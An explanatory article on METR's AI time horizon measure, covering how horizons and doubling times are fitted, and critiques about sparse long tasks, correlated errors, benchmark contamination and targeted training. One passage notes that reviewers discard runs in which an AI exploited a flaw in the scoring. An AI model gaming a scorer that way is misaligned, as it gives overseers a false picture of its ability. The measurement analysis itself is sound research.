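# Statistical critiques and reanalyses of the AI time horizon trend

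## How time horizons and their growth trend are estimated

The time horizon measures an AI's capability as a length of human working time. An AI with a time horizon of one hour has an estimated 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. METR, a research nonprofit, proposed the measure in March 2025 and found that the time horizons of leading AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart of that trend became widely known. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) recount in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that *The New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the long-run doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They also say the chart helped prompt calls for slower AI development from figures such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

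Researchers estimate a time horizon by fitting a statistical model to the results of many test runs, because they can't observe it directly. METR publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders can repeat the fit, change its assumptions and see how the trend changes.

METR first fits a curve for each AI that relates its success rate to task length, and reads the AI's time horizon off the curve. It then plots the time horizons on a logarithmic scale against the AIs' release dates and fits a straight line. The slope of this line gives the doubling time.

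### The tasks and their human times

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, wanted a single scale that could measure both GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could do little more than continue a text, and the agents of 2025. Ordinary benchmarks cover too narrow a range of difficulty for this, so weak AIs score zero on the hard ones and strong AIs soon solve nearly all of the easy ones. The researchers assembled 170 tasks from three sources.

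Most of the tasks came from HCAST, a collection of software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning tasks. The 97 HCAST tasks take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. One of the one-minute tasks is to find a simple fact from Wikipedia, a nine-minute task is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast. RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, all rated at eight hours. The remaining 66 tasks, called SWAA (software atomic actions), are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. METR wrote them because the oldest AIs failed everything that took a person longer than a minute.

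Where possible, each task's human time comes from a baseline, meaning timed attempts by people. For HCAST, METR used professionals with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the AIs, with their screens recorded to prevent cheating, and earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The human time is the geometric mean of only the successful attempts. This average is based on ratios, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary mean would give two and a half.

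For the 21 HCAST tasks in the 2025 suite that had no successful baseline, researchers estimated the human time from looser trial runs and from similar tasks. RE-Bench problems have no natural finishing point, and people had to do as well as they could, so Kwa and colleagues set the human time of every RE-Bench task at eight hours. For SWAA, METR employees answered the questions in a web application that stopped timing when they chose an answer. Altogether, the paper draws on more than 800 human attempts and 2,529 hours of work.

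The people who set these times had no prior familiarity with the tasks. On its web page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Attempts and scoring

The AIs get the same instructions as the people. Each AI runs inside a scaffold, software that lets it execute commands, read the output and decide what to do next. An AI can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Kwa and colleagues ran each AI about eight times on each task. More recently, METR has used six runs, after which reviewers look for any in which the AI exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

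A program scores every attempt, and METR converts the score to a pass or a fail. Most tasks allow only those two outcomes. For tasks with a range of scores, such as making a piece of code run faster, METR sets the passing threshold at a human level of performance. On HCAST, the threshold is the target that the human baseliners were trying to reach. On RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours on the problem. An AI that gets most of the way to the threshold receives the same fail as one that makes no progress, and this loses the most information on hard tasks.

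### Stage one: the success curve

METR now has, for each AI, a list of tasks with a human time and a share of attempts passed. It summarises the list with a success curve:

p = σ(b(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted probability that the AI completes a task, and t is the task's human time. The two unknowns are h, the AI's time horizon, and b, a positive slope parameter that sets how fast p falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and turns zero into one half. When a task's human time equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%.

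The same formula is simpler when written as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^b

If an AI has a time horizon h of 60 minutes and a slope parameter b of 1, its odds of success on a four-hour task are h/t = 60/240, or one to four, which is a probability of 20%. Its 80% horizon is the length of task that it completes four times out of five. The odds are then four to one, so t is a quarter of h, or 15 minutes. In general, the horizon at probability p is h(1/p − 1)^(1/b), which for 80% is h(1/4)^(1/b). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest AI in their paper, Kwa and colleagues estimated a similar 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes.

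A different slope parameter changes the picture even if the time horizon stays at 60 minutes. With b = 2 the AI's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, and its chance on a four-hour task drops to 6%. With b = 0.5 the 80% horizon shrinks to under four minutes, while the chance on the four-hour task rises to 33%. Two AIs at the same height on METR's chart can thus differ a good deal in how far one could rely on them for short jobs. (The number b also depends on the base of the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian work in base 2, where a slope of 1 becomes about 0.69 and the curve is the same.)

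To find h and b, METR looks for the pair of values under which the observed passes and fails are most probable. In symbols, it maximises the sum, over all tasks, of

w × [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

where S is the share of attempts that the AI passed on a task, p is the curve's prediction for that task and w is a weight. Confident mistakes cost the most in this sum. If the curve gives the AI a 90% chance and it fails, the penalty is 2.3; if the curve gives it 50%, the penalty is 0.7.

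The approach descends from item response theory, the statistics behind many educational tests, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together from the pattern of answers. METR instead uses the time a task takes humans as the measure of its difficulty, which allows it to state an AI's ability in minutes and hours. Kwa and colleagues had some evidence for this substitution. When they regressed the average success rate of all their AIs on the logarithm of human time, the fit accounted for about 83% of the variation. Tasks of equal length could still differ greatly in how hard AIs find them.

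Tasks that take people about the same time differ in how hard they are for an AI. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 passed every attempt on about a third, failed every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore describes the whole group of tasks more than any one of them. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AIs typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

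### Weights and confidence intervals

HCAST and SWAA contain task families, which are groups of similar tasks such as crosswords of different sizes. An AI that can build one crossword can probably build the next, so 16 crossword tasks carry less information than 16 unrelated ones. METR therefore gives each task a weight, the w in the sum above, of one divided by the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of a quarter and the whole family has a weight of four, while a task with no similar tasks has a weight of one. This is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally, which would make the large family count 16 times as much as the single task, and weighting all families equally. METR reported in a research note on its modelling choices that dropping the weights changes the estimated horizons by less than 10%.

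METR calculates confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws new datasets at random from the existing data to estimate how much the time horizon would vary with a different sample. METR first draws task families with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families, and attempts within those tasks, in the same way. For each new dataset, it recomputes the weights and refits the success curve to get a new time horizon. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and used the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

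METR draws whole task families first, which keeps related results together. If it resampled single attempts as though each were independent, the six or eight runs on one task would count as six or eight separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would be far too narrow. The resulting intervals are wide. In METR's January 2026 estimates, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a time horizon of 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106 minutes.

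These intervals do not account for two sources of error. The bootstrap does not vary the human times, even those based on one successful attempt or a researcher's judgement. It also fits the same kind of curve every time, so the intervals do not reflect how the results would change with a different kind.

### Stage two: the doubling time

Each AI now has a single number, its time horizon, and a release date, which is the day its developer announced it. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon:

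log h = a + g × d

where d is the release date in days, a sets the height of the line and g is the growth rate. They used ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. Every AI counts as one point, whether its own interval is narrow or wide.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that the time horizon grows by the same factor in equal periods of time. Its doubling time is log 2 divided by g. For example, if the line rises from 15 minutes to 60 minutes in 424 days, the time horizon has doubled twice, so the doubling time is 212 days.

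Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval from 171 to 249 days. This is about 3.3-fold growth per year. The 80% horizons were much shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 213 days. People argue over the doubling time largely because it can be used to make forecasts. For example, OpenAI's o1 had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes eight doublings, or a little over four and a half years at 212 days each. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take a little over nine years.

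Stage one doesn't use release dates, so shuffling them would leave every time horizon unchanged. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, this makes the observed exponential growth an empirical finding, since nothing in the success curve requires later AIs to have longer horizons. Only stage two fits a straight line, and that regression will produce a doubling time for any set of rising points, even if the true trend is curved. The doubling time alone is therefore not evidence that growth has been steady.

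METR has changed its tasks since the first paper, and estimates from different suites are not interchangeable. TH1.0 refers to the original suite of 170 tasks from March 2025 and the estimates METR made with it for AIs released up to November 2025. METR (2026) introduced TH1.1 in January 2026 with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 have human times of eight hours or more, compared with 14 in TH1.0. TH2 refers to the longer tasks METR presented in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

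Quoted doubling times also vary with the period the trend line covers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original plot a doubling time of four months, but the original figure was seven. In TH1.1, the doubling time is near four months (131 days) only when the line starts in 2023.

### Three questions to keep apart

The growth rate can be estimated accurately when a single AI's time horizon is not, and vice versa, but disputes about the trend often confuse the two. The accuracy of a single horizon depends on how many tasks are near that length, whether their human completion times are right, and the curve fitted to them. The accuracy of the growth rate depends on how the horizons of different AIs compare, and on which AIs and dates the trend line includes. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026),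 ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in human times through the estimates of both the horizons and the growth rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A separate question is whether the time horizon captures what people use it to talk about, which statisticians call construct validity. More data of the same kind would not settle this. A time horizon always refers to some population of tasks, and in a note on the measure's limits METR (2026) acknowledged that the population behind its own suite is not very well defined. It gave the example that the suite's tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts for months involves other people. An AI with a time horizon of several months on tasks like METR's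 might therefore still be unable to do an employee's job for that long.

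## The case that the growth rate is sound even if single estimates are rough

METR defends the trend but concedes that its individual time horizon estimates are imprecise. Thomas Kwa, first author of the 2025 paper, explained this in a January 2026 note for METR. METR had recently estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa could not say whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. METR's intervals had usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, and they widened as AIs approached the top of the task suite. Kwa therefore saw little point in asking whether a new AI was 10% or 20% above the previous record.

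METR has become more cautious since then. Its *February 2026 progress report* describes even the enlarged TH1.1 suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the strongest AIs solve most of it. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues say in the full title of their November 2026 update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

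Kwa says the most important numbers were the long-run growth rate, one doubling every six or seven months, and the date when a continued trend would reach a time horizon of one working month, estimated as 2030. Tasks and human baselines were expensive, so the researchers did only enough work to estimate those two numbers robustly. Kwa thinks the paper did this well, but says there is too little data for some of the finer analyses, such as those on subsets of the tasks.

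### Why a twofold error matters little over seven years

The growth rate depends on the whole rise in time horizons since 2019, which is very large. Kwa points out that the times humans take to complete METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000. That is a little over 13 doublings, so a twofold error at either end adds or removes only one.

Halving or doubling the latest time horizon changes the doubling time only slightly in a rough calculation that uses just the first and last AI. METR instead fits a line through all of them. GPT-2, from February 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds, according to the news summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. That is 21,600 times as long, or about 14.4 doublings in 84 months, which is one every 5.8 months. If the true value for Opus 4.6 were six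 hours, there would be 13.4 doublings and the doubling time would be 6.3 months. If it were 24 hours, the doubling time would be 5.5 months.

The actual uncertainty about Opus 4.6's time horizon is larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the central figure literally. But putting the two ends of that interval into the same calculation gives doubling times of 6.4 and 5.0 months, respectively. The time horizon is too uncertain to plan a project around, but the long-run growth rate is still fairly well determined.

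A fitted line is even less sensitive to an error in one AI's estimated time horizon, because the other points also determine its slope. With eleven AIs spaced evenly in time, a twofold error in the last estimate changes the total rise of the least-squares line by 0.45 doublings, compared with one full doubling for a line through only the first and last points. The exact figure depends on the spacing, and METR's AIs are clustered towards the recent end.

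### Errors that the AIs share

Many errors affect several AIs in the same direction. If METR happens to pick hour-long tasks that are unusually easy for AIs, it will overestimate every AI whose time horizon is near an hour. Suppose an error multiplies all the time horizons by the same factor c. The trend line then becomes

log(ch) = (a + log c) + g × d

Multiplying every time horizon by the same factor c moves the trend line up by log c but leaves the growth rate g unchanged. Kwa and colleagues found that AIs tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The average correlation between two AIs' results was 0.73, and it was still 0.40 after they adjusted for task length and each AI's ability. They were therefore more confident in the growth rate than in any particular AI's time horizon.

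This argument is weaker for AIs that are far apart. The estimate for GPT-2 depends on tasks that take people a few seconds, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 on tasks that take many hours. A mistake about the long tasks would shift only the estimates for recent AIs, which would change the slope of the trend. Kwa argues that the range of task lengths is wide enough to limit the effect on the slope, even from errors that grow with task length, and that it hardly matters whether GPT-2's true value is half a second or three seconds. But Kwa also relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025 because most of the longer tasks have no baselines.

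METR has already corrected one error that affected some AIs more than others. The error was in regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered recent AIs' time horizons by up to 20% and those of earlier AIs by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If it applied only to the last AI in the seven-year calculation, it would lengthen the doubling time by about four days.

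### The same error over a few months

An error in one estimate changes the growth rate much more when the two AIs being compared were released close together. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in TH1.0. Opus 4.5, released about three and a half months later, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That is slightly more than one doubling, which gives a doubling time of about three months. If the true value for Opus 4.5 were twice as high, the doubling time would be under two months. If it were half as high, the doubling time would be nearly four years, because the two AIs would be almost level.

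METR's own revisions show that this is a practical problem. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used the larger suite and raised the estimates for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and for Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320. Both changes were well within the original confidence intervals, but together they lengthen the doubling time between the two AIs from about three months to about six.

In the same revision, the doubling time for the trend from 2019 onwards barely changed, going from 195.8 days to 196.5. This was partly because METR had no new estimates for the AIs from before 2023 and reused the old ones. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend starting in 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend starting in 2024. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. The difference had little effect on the seven-year average, but it made the doubling time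 since 2023 look about a fifth shorter.

Kwa's defence therefore applies to the average growth rate over many years. It gives much less support to claims that progress has sped up or stalled over the last few releases.

The researchers ran into this problem while writing the original paper. David Rein, a co-author, recalls in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the first version of the chart, from December 2024, used only that year's AIs and showed a doubling every four months. Kwa and colleagues describe similar early work without the seconds-long SWAA tasks, in which AIs from 2023 onwards gave a doubling time of about six months with very wide error bars, and AIs from 2024 alone gave about three months. The researchers decided that forecasts from such data would not be robust, so they added the SWAA tasks and extended the line back to 2019 with GPT-2, GPT-3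 and GPT-3.5.

The researchers also tested the trend by fitting a line to AIs from 2023 to 2025, using only the longer tasks. This line had a doubling time of 191 days, compared with 212 days for the trend that included the older AIs. They extended the line backwards and found that it agreed well with that trend. This is useful evidence that the long-run rate does not come entirely from the SWAA tasks, though only three older AIs were available for the test.

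Rein makes the same distinction between long and short periods in the AXRP interview, calling the trend over five or so years "extremely robust" but fitting separate lines to parts of a record with 10 or 15 points "pretty sketchy". Rein's best guess, held with very low confidence, was that time horizons had been doubling every four months since 2024.

### How far the errors move a forecast

Kwa and colleagues also tested how errors in their data would affect the forecast date at which an AI reaches a time horizon of one working month. In a forecast that starts from o1, a doubling time twice as long delays that date by almost five years, but halving o1's time horizon delays it by only 0.6 years, the time needed for one more doubling. By the same arithmetic, a tenfold overestimate of o1's time horizon would delay the date by only about two years.

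They then changed the inputs at random, refitted the trend and recorded the new date. They did this 10,000 times for each of these sources of error:

- the tasks in the suite, which they resampled to see what a different selection would have given;
- the AIs' attempts at each task;
- the AIs on the chart;
- the settings of the fit, with ten combinations of task weighting and regularization;
- the human times, each of which they multiplied by a random factor based on how much real baselines varied.

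With all of these combined, the central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. Resampling the tasks and attempts contributed most of the spread, because the suite was small and tasks of the same length varied greatly in difficulty for AIs. The analysis gave a low probability to growth much slower than one doubling every eight months.

The researchers repeated the forecast using only the 2024–2025 trend. This gave an earlier forecast, with half of the probability in 2027 and early 2028. They had much less confidence in this version because it was based on only six AIs.

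Random errors in the human times had little effect, but this part of the test was mild because each task received its own independent error, so overestimates on some tasks tended to cancel underestimates on others. The errors would not cancel if METR had underestimated the human times for most of the long tasks. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis, which treated the human times more thoroughly, also found only small changes in the doubling time. It too left a possible bias untested, which would arise if METR assigned its stronger baseliners to the harder tasks.

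The two-year interval also assumes that the past trend continues. Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty about the future to changes in the growth rate and the difference between their tasks and real work, neither of which they included in the calculation. The interval is best read as a measure of how precisely the data available in early 2025 determined the trend line.

### The check on SWE-bench Verified

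All of these tests reuse METR's own tasks. For an outside comparison, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to published results for six AIs, from GPT-4 to o1, on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. The time horizons again rose roughly exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days for AIs from 2024 on METR's tasks.

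The researchers traced the difference to the benchmark's human times. Annotators had estimated these without timing anyone, by sorting the problems into four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. The estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR converted each band to a single figure, which for the shortest band was 3.9 minutes. It then had people attempt four problems from that band, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean was 33 minutes, more than eight times the assumed figure. Two attempts in the one-to-four-hour band averaged 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120.

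Underestimating how long the easy problems take makes growth look too fast, because weaker AIs mostly solve easy problems and so their time horizons come out too short. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o1, the time horizon grew 43-fold on SWE-bench Verified, from 1.2 to 51 minutes, but less than fivefold on METR's tasks, from 8.6 to 39 minutes.

METR's explanation is plausible, although it relies on timings for only six problems. The check supports the finding that time horizons were rising quickly and roughly exponentially, but it offers little support for a particular doubling time. It also provides an example of an error that varies with task length and distorts the growth rate over a short period.

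*WeirdML Time Horizons*, a later comparison that covers more time, applies the approach to a different machine learning benchmark and finds a doubling about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. Its author considers this fairly consistent with METR's seven months. METR's trend lines starting in 2023 are a closer comparison, and the WeirdML result falls between their doubling times of 131 and 165 days (4.3 and 5.4 months). However, language models estimated how long the tasks take humans, so an error that grows with task length could affect this result too.

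METR reports similar exponential trends in domains other than software, but the time horizons themselves differ widely between domains. Kwa notes that those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

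## The case that too few tasks support the recent estimates

The long-run growth rate draws on tasks of every length, but a single AI's time horizon depends mostly on the tasks near that length. In *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025), shash42, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, counted those tasks. During 2025 the highest time horizon rose from about one hour to more than four, yet METR's original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours. shash42 thought this was far too few for the conclusions people were drawing about when AI would match humans, which companies and countries were ahead, and what researchers should work on. (The same post argues that time horizons add little to ordinary benchmark scores, which is a separate objection.)

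METR accepted much of this. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most tasks took people eight hours or less, leading AIs could already complete many of them, and METR was building longer ones. One of the original paper's authors replied to shash42 that the limited number and range of tasks was near the top of a list of reasons people overrate the measure. Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that the number of tasks had been fine at first, but that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem.

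Commenters disagreed about how much this weakens the recent estimates. One argued that six years of earlier results and similar trends on other benchmarks also support them. Another replied that the AI industry has changed so much that the older results are little help in predicting the future, and that nobody has a good measure of the recent trend.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and six failed tasks

shash42's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reported time horizon of 59 minutes. It succeeded almost 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, with a margin of 15 percentage points either way. That seems to put its 50% point above an hour. But it never succeeded on the six tasks of two to four hours, and those failures pulled the whole success curve down. shash42 noted that the curve ran below the 95% intervals for tasks of one to two hours and also for those of 30 to 60 minutes.

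A slope parameter of about 1 matches the AI's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With that slope, the curve gives the AI a 41% chance of success on an 85-minute task and 26% on a 170-minute task, the logarithmic midpoints of the two ranges. The AI therefore did better than the curve predicts on the shorter group and worse on the longer one.

The groups are too small for either gap to be strong evidence. Suppose the AI can either always or never do each of the six longer tasks, with a 26% chance of "always". It would then fail all six about 17% of the time by luck. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, in which the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. An AI that fails one of these will probably fail others, so failing all six is even less surprising.

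The 15-point margin is probably too narrow as well. The one-to-two-hour range had eight tasks, and METR ran each AI about eight times per task. If all 64 attempts were independent, the margin would be about 12 points. If the AI always passed some tasks and always failed the rest, there would be only eight independent results and the margin would be about 34 points. Nguyen and Fithian call the assumption of independent attempts "certainly wrong", although they add that the success curves may still be right. In their own model, tasks in the same family share part of their difficulty, and repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same outcome.

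Repeated attempts at the same task seem to add little information. In METR's results for GPT-5, only about a third of the tasks near the model's time horizon had a mix of successes and failures. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six attempts at one task would give about as much information about its overall success rate as 1.4 independent attempts. By this rough estimate, 84 attempts at 14 tasks are equivalent to about 19 independent attempts.

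shash42 suspected that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the six tasks because Anthropic, its developer, had avoided training it on cybersecurity, where skills can be misused. This is a guess, and bad luck would explain the failures almost as well. The time horizon could be somewhat more than an hour, which the TH1.0 interval of 28 to 94 minutes already allows.

### How far one or two successes move an estimate

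shash42 also argued that solving one or two more tasks would raise a time horizon significantly. A simplified fit shows by how much. Suppose that the slope parameter is fixed, every task has equal weight, and the tasks are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The best-fitting curve is then the one that predicts exactly as many successes as the AI had. If the AI solves one more task, the curve has to move to the right by the distance between two neighbouring tasks.

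The 14 tasks that take one to four hours span two doublings of length, or seven tasks per doubling. One more success therefore raises the time horizon by a seventh of a doubling, or about 10%, and two raise it by 22%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would then be 65 or 72 minutes instead of 59. These changes could reorder AIs of similar ability, but they are small compared with the confidence interval.

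Related tasks can produce a bigger jump. If an AI became good at cybersecurity contests and solved all six of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the same calculation would raise its time horizon from 59 to 107 minutes.

METR also fits a separate slope for each AI, so a few successes on very long tasks can flatten the curve and make the 50% time horizon much longer. For example, an AI that completes 30-minute tasks 80% of the time has a time horizon of two hours if its slope parameter is 1. With a slope parameter of 0.6 and the same 80% point, the time horizon is five hours.

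A commenter on shash42's post suspected that this had happened with Claude Opus 4.5. The commenter compared its results by eye with the trend across Anthropic's earlier Sonnet AIs. Opus 4.5 was about a month ahead of the trend on tasks of two to four hours, on trend for those of four to eight hours, and about three months ahead on those of eight to 16 hours. Its time horizon was four and a half months ahead. If this rough reading is right, the longest tasks contributed more to the jump than the 14 that shash42 counted. But TH1.0 also had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, including the seven RE-Bench problems.

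Tasks further from the time horizon do provide some information, because the fitted curve links success rates at different lengths. Another commenter removed most of that link by estimating the success rate at each length only from tasks of similar length. The confidence intervals became a bit wider, but the overall trend was similar.

Very easy tasks help much less in estimating a strong AI's time horizon. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 98% success rate on the 82 tasks of up to four minutes. Those results are almost no help in finding the task length at which its success rate drops to half. A suite of 228 tasks can therefore be a small sample for a strong AI.

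### What the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 means

METR's first 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa explains that in 2.5% of the random redraws, the tasks would be hard enough for METR's code to return a time horizon below the lower end.

The upper end of the interval is so high because the suite had few tasks long enough for Opus 4.5 to fail. If a redraw leaves out several of those failures, little remains to limit the estimate from above. When METR published the estimate, it said that it did not think the upper end reflected the AI's real ability, and that it would be surprised by a true time horizon of more than 20 hours.

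The data support a real rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both released in 2025, but leave its size very uncertain. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is above the upper end for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 94 minutes on the same suite. One commenter therefore went too far in concluding from the width of the Opus 4.5 interval that there was too little data for any reliable conclusion.

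Adding more long tasks in METR's TH1.1 narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. The upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, and the new interval ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. However, METR had human baselines for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

### Comparing two AIs on the same tasks

Two AIs on METR's chart can have overlapping intervals and still be distinguishable if they attempted the same tasks, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts both estimates in the same direction.

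Suppose that two AIs have time horizons of 30 and 45 minutes on a hard set of tasks, and of 60 and 90 minutes on an easy set. Both estimates double on the easy set, but the second AI's time horizon is 50% longer on either set. In practice, the ratio also varies between task sets, because AIs have different strengths. If each of two estimates has a margin of error of a factor of two and their errors are independent, the margin on their ratio is a factor of about 2.7. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the margin on the ratio falls to a factor of about 1.7.

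METR's published intervals can't show this benefit because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each AI. A direct comparison would use the same redrawn tasks for both AIs each time and record the ratio of their time horizons. Kwa says only that the error bars for comparisons are "a bit smaller".

The April 2026 post makes the strongest complaint about overlapping intervals. It describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, as obviously much more capable than GPT-4, from March 2023, yet their intervals overlap substantially. LawrenceC, who works at METR, replied that the intervals are wide largely because of uncertainty about the task suite, which the AIs share, and that differences between AIs are generally significant. LawrenceC thought the real fix was probably a better way to present the uncertainty. The reply explains why overlapping intervals don't imply that two AIs are indistinguishable,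 but it did not include a test for these two.

The post also asked why METR had not paid for more long tasks, particularly ones of 16 hours to five days. LawrenceC agreed that the shortage was a problem but said that money was not the only obstacle. METR had built a set of long tasks called MirrorCode with the research group Epoch AI, but they were less representative than the tasks already in the suite, and AIs seem to have partly saturated them during development. Another commenter noted that the human baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years and were still incomplete.

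### Published topics and the charge of gaming

HCAST includes a published description of each task, sorted by how long the task takes humans. shash42 pointed out that a developer could look up what the one-to-four-hour tasks involve, generate similar problems or buy them from data suppliers, and train an AI on them. Most tasks in this range were cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. Because there were so few tasks in the range, a little targeted training could raise the time horizon noticeably.

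shash42 did not accuse any developer of doing this on purpose. Companies have other reasons to train for these skills, and shash42 cites OpenAI as openly targeting them in its Codex coding AIs. The chart might then show rapid progress because it measures what developers are working on, and progress on other kinds of work might be slower.

Kwa concedes that developers can train AIs on any task that a program can score, and that they train extensively on such tasks. If METR wants automatically scored tasks that do not overstate real-world performance, it essentially has to make them more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, which Kwa says is hard.

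A more direct form of cheating would be for an AI to have seen METR's tasks or their solutions in training. Alexander Barry checked for this in METR's March 2026 note on modelling choices by recalculating time horizons without the public tasks. These made up about 15% of TH1.1: one of the 66 SWAA tasks, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks and all five remaining RE-Bench tasks. Each public listing asks developers not to train on the tasks.

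Most time horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, some upwards and some downwards. The exception was Opus 4.6, which fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Barry looked at the public tasks on which Opus 4.5 had not already scored 100%, and found that RE-Bench accounted for almost all of the difference:

| Public task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
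| HCAST: local research | 0% | 0% |
| HCAST: symbolic regression | 0% | 83% |
| RE-Bench: nanoGPT chat training | 0% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: Rust coding contests | 25% | 100% |
| RE-Bench: small scaling law | 25% | 86% |
| RE-Bench: fix embedding | 50% | 100% |

The gains on the four RE-Bench tasks add up to nearly three more solved tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. Barry also noted that RE-Bench problems involve optimisation, and that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at optimisation in general. Barry therefore suspected that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a time horizon.

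For most AIs, this is decent evidence that leaked tasks are not inflating the 50% horizons, though the 80% horizons changed more, and many recent AIs did somewhat worse without the public tasks. But it is a poor test of shash42's argument about topics. An AI that had practised cybersecurity contests would do better on both private and public ones, so removing the public ones would not reveal the effect. Opus 4.6 fits the accidental version of the argument quite well, since it happened to be strong at a kind of problem that METR had used for several of its longest tasks.

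### Keeping only the private tasks

An earlier reanalysis went further in removing public tasks, but this left too few tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeated METR's analysis using only the HCAST tasks that METR had labelled fully private. The forecast date for an AI with a one-month time horizon moved from before 2030 to mid-2039.

A METR researcher replied that such a large change would be a reason to rethink the task suite, but suspected that the filter had caused it. The contributor had also dropped the SWAA tasks, which are private too. That left AIs from before 2023 with no measurable time horizon, so the trend covered two years instead of six. The researcher described an early METR chart with the same weakness. It used only HCAST tasks and AIs released within six months of each other, and extending its trend by 12 months gave a 95% interval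 for the time horizon of 30 minutes to two years.

The contributor put the SWAA tasks back and corrected the post. The forecast became mid-2030, only about half a year later than with all the tasks. With AIs from GPT-4o onwards, it was mid-2029, about two years later than before.

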